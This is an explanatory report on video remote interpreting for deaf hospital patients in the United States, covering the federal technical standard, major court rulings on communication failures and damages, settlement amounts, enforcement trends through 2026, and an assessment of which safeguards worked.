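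Hospitals could find out whether patients were harmed by matching interpreter logs to medical records, but nobody appears to have done this. PeaceHealth, for example, now has to log every request for an interpreter or a video session. Researchers could use such logs to compare later drug errors and return visits among deaf patients who had video, an on-site interpreter or neither. They would need to pool data from several hospitals, because each sees few signing patients, and to allow for sicker patients being more likely to get an on-site interpreter.

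## What does the law require of video interpreting, and how have courts applied it?

Since 2010, federal rules have required hospitals that use video interpreting to provide a clear picture, clear sound and trained staff. A patient who sues over a bad session usually has to prove more than a breach of those rules. To get an injunction, a court order to change the hospital's practice, the patient must show that they are likely to return. To get compensation, the patient must show that the hospital knew communication was failing and did not act. Since 2022, patients have also been unable to get compensation for emotional distress, the best-documented harm, under the main federal statutes.

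### The four requirements

The Justice Department added a standard for video interpreting to its ADA rules in September 2010. The version in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Auxiliary aids and services* (2023) requires a private hospital that chooses video to provide:

1. real-time, full-motion video and audio over a dedicated high-speed connection or a wireless one, with no lag, no choppy, blurry or grainy images, and no irregular pauses;
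2. a sharp image, large enough to show the face, arms, hands and fingers of both the interpreter and the patient, whatever position the patient is in;
3. clear, audible voices;
4. enough training for staff and others involved to set up and operate the system quickly and efficiently.

A parallel rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2019) covers hospitals run by state and local governments.

Most of the equipment failures at Bethesda would violate this standard. A picture that cuts off the interpreter's hands fails the second requirement, and a nurse needing five colleagues to start the machine suggests a failure of the fourth. The second requirement is also difficult to meet when a patient is lying flat after surgery, because the patient has to see the interpreter and be visible to the camera. The hospital therefore needs a movable stand and someone to move it.

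The rule sets no minimum bandwidth, screen size or connection time. It also does not require staff to ask the patient whether the picture is readable, or to call an on-site interpreter after a set number of minutes. Hospitals can therefore use any equipment that gives a good result, but nurses have no simple way to tell when a session has fallen below the standard.

An earlier proposal, described in Corada's *Video remote interpreting (VRI) services*, would have required hospitals to provide people trained to operate the system. The final rule requires hospitals to provide the training, so a hospital could perhaps argue that it complied because all its staff took a course, even if no one on the night shift remembers what it taught.

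The same regulation restricts who can interpret when the video fails. Staff may rely on an accompanying adult in an emergency that threatens someone's safety if no interpreter is available. Otherwise, the patient must specifically ask for that adult to interpret, the adult must agree, and relying on them must be appropriate. Staff may use a child only in such an emergency. Asking a patient's daughter to interpret because the tablet has frozen will therefore often be a second violation.

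### Who chooses between the screen and the room?

Under the ADA, a private hospital makes the final choice of communication aid. It should consult the patient whenever possible and consider how the patient communicates, how long and complicated the conversation will be, and the setting. It may then choose video over the patient's objection if video works. It can refuse an aid that would cause significant difficulty or expense, but it must then offer the best alternative it can.

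A public hospital must give "primary consideration" to what the patient asks for. If a deaf patient asks for an on-site interpreter, the hospital should provide one unless it can show that another method would be equally effective or that the request would be an undue burden. In 2016, HHS rules under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act applied this standard to health programmes that receive federal money. Nearly all private hospitals take Medicare or Medicaid payments, so the difference between public and private hospitals matters less than it used to.

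Neither standard entitles patients to an on-site interpreter on request, and courts have repeatedly distinguished the aid a patient demands from the aid the patient needs. That distinction is reasonable for a blood pressure check. A hospital that chooses video for a heart attack is taking a risk, because it remains responsible for whether the patient and doctor can understand each other.

### Silva v. Baptist Health: what counts as a failure?

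Cheylla Silva and John Paul Jebian, the two deaf patients who sued Baptist Health in 2014, counted 59 visits to its facilities between 2009 and 2016. The trial judge first ruled for the hospitals without a trial, reasoning that neither patient had shown a wrong diagnosis or treatment or could specify what they had failed to understand. According to their medical records, staff had identified the patients' main symptoms, and the patients had understood their discharge instructions.

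In 2017 the Eleventh Circuit rejected that approach. It held that the question is whether the lack of a suitable aid impaired the patient's ability to exchange medically relevant information with staff. The judges reasoned that disability law guarantees an equal chance to take part in care, and a patient may receive the right treatment without having had that chance. Hearing patients can discuss past illnesses, other possible diagnoses, side effects and cost, so it is not enough for a deaf patient to describe a symptom and leave with instructions.

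In April 2014, Silva came to South Miami Hospital because she could not feel her baby move. Staff tried to set up video interpreting, but it did not work at all, and she demanded an on-site interpreter. They asked for more time with the machine before bringing one. Under his approach, the trial judge would have given this delay little weight unless it led to worse treatment, but under the appeals court's test, a jury could treat the delay itself as a violation if it kept her from telling staff something they needed to know or from understanding what they told her.

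The law also protects deaf companions. When his father had a heart procedure in 2010, staff relied on Jebian's niece to interpret for him, although she was crying over the patient. The judges thought a jury could find that this impaired communication too.

The judges accepted, however, that communication need not be perfect, and they found evidence that video had worked at four of Silva's visits. They also declined to decide whether Baptist's internet connection was "dedicated", as the technical rule requires. Breaking that rule does not necessarily prove that a hospital violated the law, because the test is "the actual quality of the communication". By the same reasoning, a hospital with a flawless connection could still violate the law if it offered video to a patient who could not look at a screen.

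### Knowing and failing to act

A patient who proves only that communication failed can win at most an injunction. For compensation under Section 504, most federal appeals courts also require "deliberate indifference", meaning that the hospital knew harm to a protected right was substantially likely and failed to act. Gross negligence is not enough, but the patient does not have to prove hostility towards deaf people.

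Courts also have to decide whose knowledge counts as the hospital's. The Eleventh Circuit counts only the knowledge of an official with the authority to correct the problem, a test it adapted from a 1998 Supreme Court decision about schools. Because patients mostly complain to nurses, a stricter definition of "official" makes it easier for a hospital to avoid damages.

In *McCullum v. Orlando Regional Healthcare System, Inc.* (Carnes, 2014), which did not involve video, the appeals court ruled for two Florida hospitals on damages. A deaf 14-year-old boy had spent 31 days in the hospitals and had his colon removed. Staff used notes, pictures and a writing board to communicate with him, and his parents and deaf sister interpreted with home-made signs and limited ASL. Neither hospital offered an interpreter, and the family never asked for one because the parents thought it was their job to help.

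There were signs that communication was poor. Near the end of the boy's stay, his mother told nurses that she did not know much sign language, although there was no evidence that they kept using her to interpret after that. The first hospital's records also say the boy "verbalized" understanding, which is odd because the court called him deaf and mute. But his doctor believed they were communicating well, and nobody had told the staff otherwise. The hospitals' failure to ask did not amount to knowledge of a problem.

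A Florida hospital system also won *Richard Martin, et al v. Halifax Healthcare Systems, et al* (2015), in which video was one of the aids at issue. One patient needed an emergency heart catheterisation, and his doctor used gestures to reassure him and remind him to keep still. The doctor testified that such an emergency leaves little time to explain anything to any patient, which is a fair point about those few minutes but does not cover the hours afterwards.

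In the Bethesda appeal, *Sunderland* (2017), the same court decided the patients' damages claims by what staff had known and done. According to Midpage, the judges allowed claims by Sandra Sunderland, Jacqueline Gluckman, a patient named Virgadaula and the Lieses to go forward, but rejected those of Barbara Drumm, Bodil Tvede and the Donofrios. In the claims that survived, the patients had evidence that staff knew communication was failing and offered nothing better. One patient had to gesture before and after an invasive procedure, although she had asked for an on-site interpreter and her son had complained that the video was not working. The other claims failed where staff did not know the video had malfunctioned, or where they responded with another aid such as an on-site interpreter or pen and paper.

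The judges also held that a jury could treat Bethesda's nurses as officials, because nurses chose which aid a patient received and more senior staff generally did not reverse their decisions. This holding matters more than any single patient's result, because a hospital that lets nurses make the decision can no longer easily argue that nobody with real authority heard about the problem.

### Two more rulings for Baptist and Silva

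The 2017 decision sent Silva's and Jebian's case back to the trial judge, who ruled for Baptist again on damages in March 2018. The judge found no evidence that either patient had told staff at the time that communication was failing. By their own account, they had communicated by video in at least 19 of the 45 visits they listed. Baptist had interpreter policies and trained its staff in them, so the judge considered any failure at most negligence. Jebian had settled an earlier dispute with Baptist, but the judge did not accept that past settlements alone put the hospitals on notice.

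Part of this reasoning resembles the approach the appeals court had just rejected. The judge again noted that the patients could not specify what they had failed to understand, this time as evidence about what the hospitals knew. What a patient understood and what a hospital knew are different questions, but a patient who cannot tell what they missed will also struggle to complain about it at the bedside.

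In 2020 the Eleventh Circuit reversed the judge a second time. Law Street Media's *11th Cir. Rules Hospitals Must Face Unreliable Disability Accommodation Claim* reports that the judges said a pattern of ignoring the system's unreliability could amount to deliberate indifference. A jury could infer from the patients' dozens of visits that Baptist knew its machines often failed, even if neither patient had formally complained. The decision sent the damages claim back to the trial court, and it is unclear how the case ended. Both reversals meant only that a jury could reasonably find that Baptist had discriminated.

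### Basta v. Novant: one visit is enough

Neil Basta, a deaf man in North Carolina, sued over only one visit. The Fourth Circuit, a different federal appeals court, had to accept his account as true at that stage of the case (Wilkinson, 2022, *Basta v. Novant Health Incorporated*). Basta's wife, who is hearing, had life-threatening complications during her first childbirth and lost consciousness. He planned to speak for her if she lost consciousness again during her second, in June 2017.

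He asked the hospital for an on-site interpreter before the birth, and a staff member told him he would have one if he called on the way. When he called, another employee told him to ask on arrival. When he arrived, staff said they were "working on it" and brought a video device with a blurry, choppy picture. A second device had the same problem, and staff had plugged it in away from the bed, so he had to leave his wife's side to see it. For the rest of the three-day stay, he had to lip-read, but he could not do it well enough to follow what was happening.

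The trial judge dismissed the case, reasoning that a hospital is not deliberately indifferent when a machine breaks through no fault of the hospital's, and that Basta needed to allege "systemic and pervasive problems". The judge had some basis for this, since the successful patients in Florida had generally shown repeated failures. But the Justice Department disagreed, arguing in *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae* (Clarke, Calderon and Wang) that past failures can help to prove what a hospital knew but that a patient can prove it in other ways.

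The Fourth Circuit agreed and reversed the dismissal. Wilkinson reasoned that civil rights statutes protect individuals, so a person whose rights a hospital violates once does not have to show that it violated anyone else's. Basta had put the hospital on notice by asking for an interpreter. Staff also asked him to sign a form about the malfunctioning machine, which suggests they knew it was not working properly.

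The failure of two tablets on the first evening might not have been enough to show deliberate indifference. Working devices would have met the hospital's obligations, and an honest attempt to fix the problem can defeat such a claim. Basta's case rested on the hospital's failure to provide anything else for the rest of the stay, despite his repeated requests. By the third day, the hospital had had ample time to book an interpreter.

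Wilkinson was also stricter than the Eleventh Circuit about the technical standard, stating that a video system that does not meet it is not an appropriate auxiliary aid. Under that reading, a hospital could not rely on a tablet with a choppy picture as its defense. The difference would rarely change a result, because a picture bad enough to break the rule usually impairs communication as well. It could matter if a hospital had trained nobody to use the system but a patient's session went well because a visiting technician was there by chance.

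Patients still lose where the evidence points only to carelessness or where a court is less willing to infer knowledge. The Eleventh Circuit (2021) ruled against a patient of a urology practice because she had shown, at most, that the practice was negligent in selecting an interpreter. ECRI's *Hospital Not Liable for Disability Discrimination against Deaf Patient* (2022) reports that a Louisiana hospital was found not liable to a deaf man with a gunshot wound who went six days without an on-site interpreter, although staff knew he was deaf and "virtually illiterate".

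There is a reasonable case for requiring knowledge before a hospital owes damages. Staff who improvise during an emergency shouldn't make their hospital liable for every honest misjudgement, and a hospital can hardly fix a fault that nobody has reported. But the requirement also rewards hospitals for not finding out. A hospital that asks every deaf patient whether they can follow the interpreter and ignores the answers is in a worse legal position than one that never asks, even though hospitals are supposed to consult patients under the regulation. The court in *Basta* reduced this problem by treating a request for an interpreter as notice, but that does little for patients like the boy in *McCullum*, whose family did not know they could ask.

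### Who can get an injunction?

A patient who cannot prove deliberate indifference can still ask for an injunction. Clarke and colleagues point out that under the ADA, a private patient can get only an injunction and legal fees from a private hospital. But to seek an injunction, the patient needs "standing", a personal stake in the order. Past mistreatment is not enough, and the patient must face a real and immediate likelihood of returning and having the same trouble.

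Silva and Jebian easily met this test. They had visited Baptist's facilities dozens of times, their doctors were nearby, Baptist held their records, and the video had failed them repeatedly. The boy in *McCullum* did not, because surgeons had removed the organ that was making him ill and he had no clear reason to return. Of the nine Bethesda patients, only Gluckman had standing. Her membership in the Florida Association of the Deaf gave the association standing too.

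The table shows how far each claim got on appeal. "Could proceed" means that a court allowed the claim to continue, not that the claim succeeded.

| Case | What staff knew or did | Damages | Injunction |
|---|---|---|---|
| *McCullum* (2014) | Nobody asked for an interpreter | Failed | Failed, return unlikely |
| *Sunderland* (2017): Gluckman | Patient said she could not follow the video, and staff offered no effective alternative | Could proceed | Could proceed |
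| *Sunderland* (2017): Sunderland, Virgadaula, the Lieses | Evidence that staff knew communication was failing | Could proceed | Failed, return unlikely |
| *Sunderland* (2017): Drumm, Tvede, the Donofrios | Staff did not know or offered another aid | Failed | Failed, return unlikely |
| *Silva* (2017 and 2020) | Repeated video failures over many visits | Could proceed | Could proceed |
| *Basta* (2022) | Two failed devices, then repeated requests without result | Could proceed | Basta conceded he lacked standing |

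Oddly, the standing rule leaves chronically ill patients best placed to get a hospital's practice changed. Someone who comes in once for a successful operation cannot ask for a court order to change it, even if the practice stays the same for the next deaf patient. An association can partly solve this, since it needs only one member who is likely to return.

Relatives are in an even weaker position. The boy's parents and sister in *McCullum* sued in their own right because the hospitals had relied on them to interpret. Carnes held that relatives can sue only if the hospital excluded them, denied them a benefit or discriminated against them personally, and that having to interpret for a sick child did not qualify. Basta and Jebian could sue as companions because they were deaf themselves and needed to communicate with staff.

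### Cummings and the price of distress

In April 2022 the Supreme Court limited the damages patients can recover. Jane Cummings, who is deaf and legally blind, had asked a Texas physical therapy practice, Premier Rehab Keller, for an ASL interpreter. The practice refused and said the therapist could communicate with her through notes, lip-reading or gestures. She sought care elsewhere and sued the practice under Section 504 and the Affordable Care Act, seeking damages for humiliation, frustration and emotional distress.

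The court ruled against her by six votes to three in *Cummings v. Premier Rehab Keller*. Both statutes apply to organisations that accept federal money, and Chief Justice Roberts treated that acceptance as something like a contract. An organisation is liable only for remedies it could have expected when it took the money. Courts do not normally award damages for emotional distress when someone breaks a contract, so he concluded that a clinic would not have expected to pay them.

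Justice Breyer, dissenting, argued that contract law allows damages for emotional distress when a breach is especially likely to cause it, and that discrimination is such a breach. Roberts replied that the exception was too narrow and unusual for recipients of federal money to have known about it. Breyer's argument seems particularly strong for hospitals, where a person who cannot find out what is happening to them or to their spouse will predictably be frightened. But the majority asked what organisations had agreed to, and the harm to patients carries less weight on that question.

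*Cummings* also undercuts much of what patients gained in *Silva*, the 2017 ruling that lets a patient prove discrimination without showing that treatment went wrong. Such a patient can now claim damages for very little. *Basta*, decided eight months after *Cummings*, does not mention it because the appeal concerned only whether Basta had a case.

Suppose a deaf father goes through the same three days as Basta, his wife and baby are healthy, and a jury finds the hospital deliberately indifferent. He cannot recover damages under Section 504 for his fear during the birth. If he later loses a day's pay, say $200, to go back and have the birth explained to him, he can claim that. He might also claim the value of the interpreter he should have had, which for three eight-hour days on site would be $2,280 at the Kansas contract's price. Courts disagree about such claims because some treat them as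 claims for emotional distress. His total would be between $200 and $2,480. If he had lost no pay and the court rejected the claim for the interpreter's value, he might receive a token dollar.

He could also ask for legal fees, which may far exceed the award, although judges can reduce them sharply when a plaintiff wins only a token sum. Few lawyers would take the case for a share of $2,480, so finding one depends heavily on the prospect of fees. He could seek an injunction if he expected to use the hospital again, for example because the couple planned another child.

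Patients can still seek damages for physical pain. Eisenberg & Baum, a law firm that also represented Basta, won a jury verdict in October 2023 for Irven Wade against a public hospital in Nevada. According to the firm, the hospital knew Wade was deaf but provided no interpreter for four days, and writing notes with broken wrists caused him excruciating pain. Few patients have an injury that makes the lack of an interpreter so directly painful.

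Some state anti-discrimination laws still allow damages for emotional distress. When the Justice Department sues a private hospital under the ADA, it can also ask the court to award money to patients. The part of the ADA that covers private hospitals does not depend on federal funding, so the contract reasoning in *Cummings* does not obviously apply to it.

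## What did enforcement cost hospitals, and did it change them?

Enforcement has cost most hospitals little. Where the sum is known, hospitals that settled complaints over interpreters usually paid $200,000 or less, although three providers in Washington State set aside between $350,000 and $2 million for other patients they may have failed. Hospitals that settled also promised better policies and training, but some drew similar complaints again within a few years.

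### Who complained, and what hospitals paid

Deaf patients can sue or complain to the Justice Department or HHS, and some cases combine these routes. In January 2005 seven deaf people sued over communication at Laurel Regional Hospital in Maryland, where staff had relied on notes and lip-reading. The hospital occasionally used a video device, but the plaintiffs found it unsatisfactory and the staff untrained, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Gillespie v. Dimensions Health Corporation*. The Justice Department joined the case in 2006 and argued that the hospital could and should provide video interpreting and train staff to use it.

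The Inova case in Virginia, known as *Heisley*, began with a deaf couple whose son was born with serious heart defects. They complained about communication during his birth and treatment, according to the National Association of the Deaf, whose lawyers helped represent them. Inova paid $120,000 to the people affected and a $25,000 penalty, the Justice Department announced in 2011.

An archived Justice Department list of health care cases includes about 45 settlements over interpreters and other communication aids from October 2011 to November 2020. About half were with hospitals or hospital groups. The list is incomplete, since it omits the 2017 agreement with the University of Vermont Medical Center.

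The table lists the main cases with a reasonably clear account of the complaint. "Video" means patients complained about video interpreting, and "none" means no suitable interpreter came.

| Settled | Provider | Complaint | Type | To patients | To the government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Laurel Regional, Maryland | Notes and lip-reading, occasional poor video | Both | Confidential | Not stated |
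| March 2011 | Inova, Virginia | Deaf parents of a sick newborn | None | $120,000 | $25,000 |
| December 2014 | Franciscan St. James, Illinois | Repeated requests during a 2011 stay | None | $70,000 | Not stated |
| January 2017 | Overlake, Washington | Delivery ending in a caesarean | None | $200,000 in all | Included |
| Late 2017 | University of Vermont Medical Center | Slow or faulty video, complaints from 2010 | Video | Two patients compensated | Not stated |
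| June 2020 | Riverside Medical Clinic, California | Clinic insisted on video that did not work | Video | $5,000 | $1,000 |
| November 2020 | Swedish First Hill, Washington | Video offered to deaf-blind patients | Video | $90,000 | $50,000 |
| October 2021 | Kaiser, Washington | About 400 failures in four years | None | $1 million fund | $85,000 |
| July 2023 | UW Medical Center – Northwest, Washington | Ineffective video around surgery | Video | $40,000 | Not stated |
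| February 2024 | PeaceHealth Southwest, Washington | Hospital stay in March 2020 | None | $75,000 | $10,000 |
| February 2024 | Providence, Washington (private suit) | Frozen and blurred video | Video | Not stated | – |
| November 2024 | MultiCare, Washington | Relatives interpreted around surgery | None | $280,000 and $2 million fund | $95,000 |
| September 2025 | Sunrise Hospital, Nevada | Deaf father of an emergency patient | None | $30,000 | $5,000 |
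| December 2025 | Polyclinic, Washington | Deaf-blind patient's appointments | None | $25,000 and $350,000 fund | $25,000 |
| January 2026 | Brattleboro Memorial, Vermont | Emergency visits from 2018 | None | Fund, size not stated | Not stated |
| April 2026 | Essentia Health West, North Dakota and Minnesota | Faulty video at an ultrasound, no qualified interpreter in labour | Both | None mentioned | None mentioned |

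Only seven of these 16 cases involved video, and the largest known payment among them was Swedish's $140,000. The three funds of known size all followed complaints that suitable interpreters had not come. A missing interpreter is probably easier to document than a useless video session, because an administrator can find an unfilled request in the booking system years later.

The remedies also helped spread video interpreting, as at St. Francis in Kansas. Arrowhead Regional Medical Center in California settled two complaints about missing interpreters in 2016, and the Justice Department had it set up video interpreting as one of the remedies. The agreement with Kaiser in Washington requires it to contract for video interpreting when an on-site interpreter is not possible. These video systems could lead to new complaints, as happened at Bethesda after its 2006 settlement.

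### Does it pay to skip the interpreter?

Only the Kaiser settlement allows a rough estimate of the cost per failure. Prosecutors found about 400 occasions in four years when staff requested an interpreter and none came, or when patients or companions raised other communication problems, according to the Justice Department's *DOJ and Kaiser Foundation Health Plan of Washington settle claims*. The $1 million fund comes to about $2,500 per occasion, or about $2,710 with the $85,000 paid to the government.

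If all 400 were missed clinic appointments, each on-site booking would have cost $190 (the Kansas contract's price for the two-hour minimum), and patients claimed the whole fund, then Kaiser saved $76,000 and paid $1,085,000, about 14 times as much. On these assumptions, an organisation would save money on average by skipping interpreters only if its chance of getting caught was below 7 percent.

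The same calculation works for a hospital stay. The table uses the earlier prices for three days, $2,280 on site or $675 by video, and treats each payment as the price of a single stay.

| Failure | Saved by not booking on site | Paid after a settlement | Break-even chance of getting caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic appointment, no interpreter (Kaiser) | $190 | $2,710 | 7% |
| Three-day stay, no interpreter (PeaceHealth) | $2,280 | $85,000 | 2.7% |
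| Three-day stay, ineffective video (UW Medical Center – Northwest) | $1,605 | $40,000 | 4% |

These percentages are low, but most hospitals' actual chance of a federal settlement is probably much lower. The Justice Department's archived list includes about 23 settlements with hospitals or hospital groups over nine years. If the country has roughly 6,000 hospitals, about one in 600 would settle in any four-year period. Even if the list included only one settlement in ten, the chance would be under 2 percent.

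Hospitals around Seattle were much more likely to face a settlement. When MultiCare settled in 2024, the Justice Department counted it as the eighth health care settlement over interpreters that the U.S. Attorney's office for western Washington had reached in eight years. If the district has 60 hospitals, each had about a 7 percent chance of settling over four years, which is close to the break-even point for Kaiser. Providers that fail hundreds of patients should face a higher risk than average because more people can complain.

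If the payment is small, a violation may save more than it costs even when getting caught is certain. Riverside paid $6,000 in total. The clinic would save $140 on each 20-minute appointment by using video instead of an on-site interpreter, so it would recover that amount after 43 appointments.

Hospitals also pay lawyers, and agreements typically require them to train staff and report to the government. Training 2,000 employees for an hour at $40 an hour would cost $80,000, twice what UW Medical Center – Northwest paid its patient. But a hospital that obeyed the law would have trained its staff anyway, so only the legal fees and the reporting count as a penalty.

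A fund can also cost a hospital less than the announced amount. Polyclinic gets back whatever remains of its $350,000 after the administrator processes the claims, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Attorney's Office and Polyclinic resolve allegations*. If 50 patients each received $2,500, the clinic would pay $125,000 and recover $225,000. The administrator must find and contact the patients, and some will have moved or will not reply.

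The assumption that hospitals skip interpreters to save money is the weakest one, because in many of the Kaiser incidents staff had requested an interpreter and nobody came. A large penalty can still persuade managers to contract with more agencies, but it cannot fix a shortage of interpreters. Part of the problem in Washington may have been how the state arranged them, since its Medicaid agency, the Health Care Authority, agreed with the Justice Department in 2018 to improve how it administered sign language interpreting for appointments.

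### Years between complaint and remedy

Several people complained about Kaiser around May 2017, and another did in February 2018, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *DOJ Investigation of Kaiser Health Plan of Washington*. The settlement came in October 2021, more than four years after the first complaints, and was followed by two years of monitoring. There were about 400 failures but only a handful of complaints.

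Other federal cases took about as long. Arrowhead settled in 2016 over a complaint from 2012, and MultiCare in 2024 over one from 2020. During the MultiCare investigation, a second deaf-blind patient reported that the health system had failed him in the same way. UW Medical Center – Northwest settled sooner, 27 months after the patient's stay.

The Vermont hospital had the longest wait between first complaint and federal agreement. Five deaf patients worked with the lawyer Barbara Prine on seven complaints from 2010 onwards, and the hospital settled several before any investigation began, VTDigger reported. HHS announced the federal agreement in December 2017, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Trauma Center Agrees to Ensure Effective Communication with Deaf Individuals* (2017). Prine described "years of not getting traction" before the hospital changed its policies. Settling individual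 complaints can compensate patients quickly, but it apparently did not fix the service for later patients.

Some private suits moved faster. Northwest Hospital in Seattle settled within ten months and Providence within 19. Those plaintiffs mainly wanted policy changes, which hospitals may accept more readily than large payments. Private cases can also be very slow when a hospital contests them. Silva and Jebian sued Baptist Health in 2014, and the case was still going in 2020.

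Delayed enforcement weakens a hospital's incentive to improve, because the managers who made the decisions may have left and the hospital has kept its savings in the meantime. Delay can also make a settlement more expensive if failures accumulate; Polyclinic's fund, for example, covers almost five years.

### Did hospitals improve?

Northwest Hospital is the clearest sign that one round of promises was not enough. Three deaf people and an advocacy group for abused deaf women sued it in July 2016. In May 2017 it agreed to improve its policies, train all staff who dealt with patients, and appoint coordinators, according to Disability Rights Advocates' *Abused Deaf Women's Advocacy Services, et al. v. Northwest Hospital*. In April 2021 the hospital, by then renamed UW Medical Center – Northwest, failed the deaf surgical patient for whom video was ineffective. Its second agreement added three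 years of review by prosecutors, who can sue if the hospital breaks it, according to the Justice Department's *DOJ and UW Medical Center*.

Swedish Edmonds, also near Seattle, settled in October 2014 after a deaf mother got no interpreter during her 13-year-old son's stay of more than five hours in the emergency room, according to the Justice Department's *Swedish Hospital Agrees to Settle Claim*. Its sister hospital, Swedish First Hill, failed the deaf-blind patients in 2018 and 2019. The Edmonds campus was also part of the 2024 agreement with Providence, according to Disability Rights Advocates' *Spencer v. Providence St. Joseph Health*. In Ohio, ProMedica settled over its Toledo hospital in 2015 and over the wider health system in 2019. These later agreements do not necessarily mean the original hospital broke its promises, because large groups run many sites and complaints can concern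 earlier events.

A second complaint is also a poor measure of whether service got worse. A hospital that treats hundreds of deaf patients could halve its failures and still receive a second complaint, and patients who know a neighbour won a settlement may be more willing to complain. The cluster around Seattle partly reflects prosecutors who took an interest in these cases. One of them, Susan Kas, negotiated the PeaceHealth and Polyclinic settlements and helped negotiate MultiCare's.

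Still, if publicity deterred other providers, the effect should have been strongest there. By late 2024 the same office had announced settlements with Kaiser, which ran 41 medical facilities in the state, and with UW Medical Center – Northwest, PeaceHealth and MultiCare. Polyclinic operated there too, yet patients can claim under its agreement for failures from January 2021 to September 2025. The agreement does not show how many failures there were or whether they became rarer towards the end of that period.

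Some evidence suggests that investigations change the hospitals involved, sometimes before they settle. Brattleboro Memorial had already taken steps to comply, according to the Justice Department's *Brattleboro Memorial Hospital Agrees to Settlement*. The president of the Vermont medical center said it had hired an interpreter coordinator and upgraded its video equipment. The Kaiser investigation closed in October 2023, when the two-year agreement was due to end, which suggests that prosecutors saw no breach serious enough to take to court.

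The logs that hospitals must keep could provide much better evidence of whether hospitals improved. Prosecutors could compare the share of requests that went unfilled in the first and last six months of an agreement, as long as staff recorded failures honestly. For video, the logs would also need to record whether the patient could follow the interpreter. Most agreements last only one to three years, so even a good result would not show whether the improvement lasted after reporting stopped.

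### Federal enforcement in 2026

The Justice Department's Civil Rights Division shrank from about 400 attorneys to 110 by June 2025, according to Human Rights Watch's *Remedies Abandoned* (2026), which drew on interviews with current and former staff. The Arizona Daily Star reported that many of the department's most experienced disability rights lawyers took buyouts or moved to other work. Senator Welch's office (2025) published new policy statements directing the division's lawyers to prioritise President Trump's executive orders, and said the division had since dropped investigations, cases and settlements. In its reply to Human Rights Watch, the division promised to act against illegal discrimination "wherever it exists" and described the lawyers who had left as "activists".

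Hospital interpreter cases have continued, partly because local U.S. Attorneys' offices handle many of them. The Nevada office settled with Sunrise Hospital in September 2025, and the Justice Department said the new policies would apply at 190 affiliated facilities across the country. If that happens, the $35,000 settlement will cover more hospitals than all the Washington settlements combined. The Polyclinic and Brattleboro settlements followed within four months.

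HHS's civil rights office announced four agreements between February and September 2026. Bayhealth in Delaware settled a complaint that a deaf man had no qualified interpreter throughout a three-day stay, according to HHS. San Juan Capestrano, a psychiatric hospital in Puerto Rico, settled in April 2026, after HHS found in 2024 that it had failed to provide a qualified interpreter for a court-ordered evaluation. The agreement with Essentia Health West, announced the same day, is the only one of the four that clearly involved faulty video. UPMC Williamsport in Pennsylvania settled in September over a patient who had no interpreter or other aid in its emergency department, HHS reported.

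None of the HHS announcements mentions a payment. The hospitals promised new policies and training, and HHS will monitor them for one or two years. HHS can in principle cut off a hospital's federal funding, which would be ruinous, but it announced no such threat in these cases. If federal work shifts from the Justice Department to HHS, a hospital that gets caught may have to do little more than the law already required. The break-even calculation would then fail, because even a hospital sure to be caught would lose less than it saved.

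The recent settlements are also a poor measure of how many new investigations the government is opening. HHS issued its findings against San Juan Capestrano in 2024, and the Brattleboro agreement covers visits as far back as 2018. Many complaints take two to four years to settle, so a sharp fall in new federal cases during 2025 might not become obvious until 2028 or 2029.

Private groups continue to sue. On 19 November 2026 the Equal Rights Center, a civil rights organisation in Washington, D.C., announced suits against MedStar Health and two other telehealth providers, alleging in *Civil Rights Organization Alleges Major Telehealth Providers Exclude Deaf* (2026) that they shut out deaf and hard-of-hearing people. Such suits can change policies, but the damages private plaintiffs can win are too small to replace the Justice Department's compensation funds.

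## Which safeguards held up?

No safeguard has clearly held up, if that means staff followed it, it caught failures, and it kept working after regulators and lawyers were no longer involved. The evidence is strongest for logs of interpreter requests that somebody outside the hospital reads, and next strongest for time limits on bringing in an on-site interpreter. Staff training, which hospitals promise in almost every settlement, has one of the worst records.

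All of this evidence is thin. Settlement agreements only show what hospitals promised, and no hospital appears to have published figures for its sign language service before and after a change. The closest is a claim by John Dempsey Hospital, part of UConn Health, in its agreement with HHS that only one other acute care hospital in Connecticut has full-time, on-site interpreters for deaf patients. This describes staffing rather than results, and the hospital made the claim during a federal review prompted by a complaint. For spoken languages, there are at least before-and-after figures for the primary care initiative, which raised professional interpreting from 57 to 66 percent of visits.

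In the table, "fair" means there is some evidence of success on at least one of the three tests. "Weak" means the safeguard mostly failed where hospitals tried it, and "unproven" means there is too little evidence to judge.

| Safeguard | Followed? | Caught or prevented failures? | Lasted? | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs and reports to an outside body | Probably, while reports were due | Yes for missing interpreters, not for bad video | Reports stop after two or three years | Fair |
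| Time limit for an on-site interpreter | Apparently, in Connecticut | Unknown | No, according to advocates | Fair |
| Interpreter certification | Not always | Probably fewer errors, but no help with a bad picture | Unknown | Fair |
| Private lawsuits | Hospitals signed detailed promises | Only for patients who sue | Not at Northwest Hospital | Fair |
| Contracts with several agencies | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unproven |
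| List of situations where staff may not use video | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unproven |
| Assessing needs on arrival | Partly | Unknown | Unknown | Unproven |
| Patient's own choice | Often not, where staff could refuse | Unknown | Unknown | Unproven |
| Coordinator on duty | Partly | Not reliably | Not at Northwest | Weak as tried |
| Technical standards | Often not | No | The rule remains, and so do the faults | Weak |
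| Staff training | Partly | No | Not at Northwest | Weak |

The weak safeguards mostly depend on a busy nurse noticing a failure that the nurse can't see and the patient can't easily report. For example, a rule to replace video when it isn't working only helps if someone at the bedside realises it isn't working. A rule to book an on-site interpreter for every signing patient's consultation before surgery doesn't have this problem, because a clerk can follow it from the appointment list. A log doesn't prevent failures by itself, but it lets someone find one months later without a patient complaint.

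### Records, and who reads them

Booking logs at Kaiser's health plan in Washington State contained more than six times as many failures as complaints did. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement Between the United States of America and Kaiser Foundation Health* counts 343 unfilled requests to Kaiser's contracted interpreter agency between May 2014 and March 2018. Over the same period, Kaiser received 53 complaints that seemed to concern communication, and only five people complained to the Justice Department.

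Keeping records did not prevent the unfilled requests, which accumulated at about seven a month for nearly four years. The records became useful when prosecutors asked to see them, which is why regular reports to an outsider are more valuable than an internal log. MultiCare must report to prosecutors and HHS every four months for three years, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *DOJ and U.S. Health and Human Services settle claims that MultiCare Health*. UW Medical Center – Northwest sends its log every six months for the same period. The Vermont medical center had to document its interactions with deaf patients and report to the state's Human Rights Commission for two and a half years, VTDigger reported.

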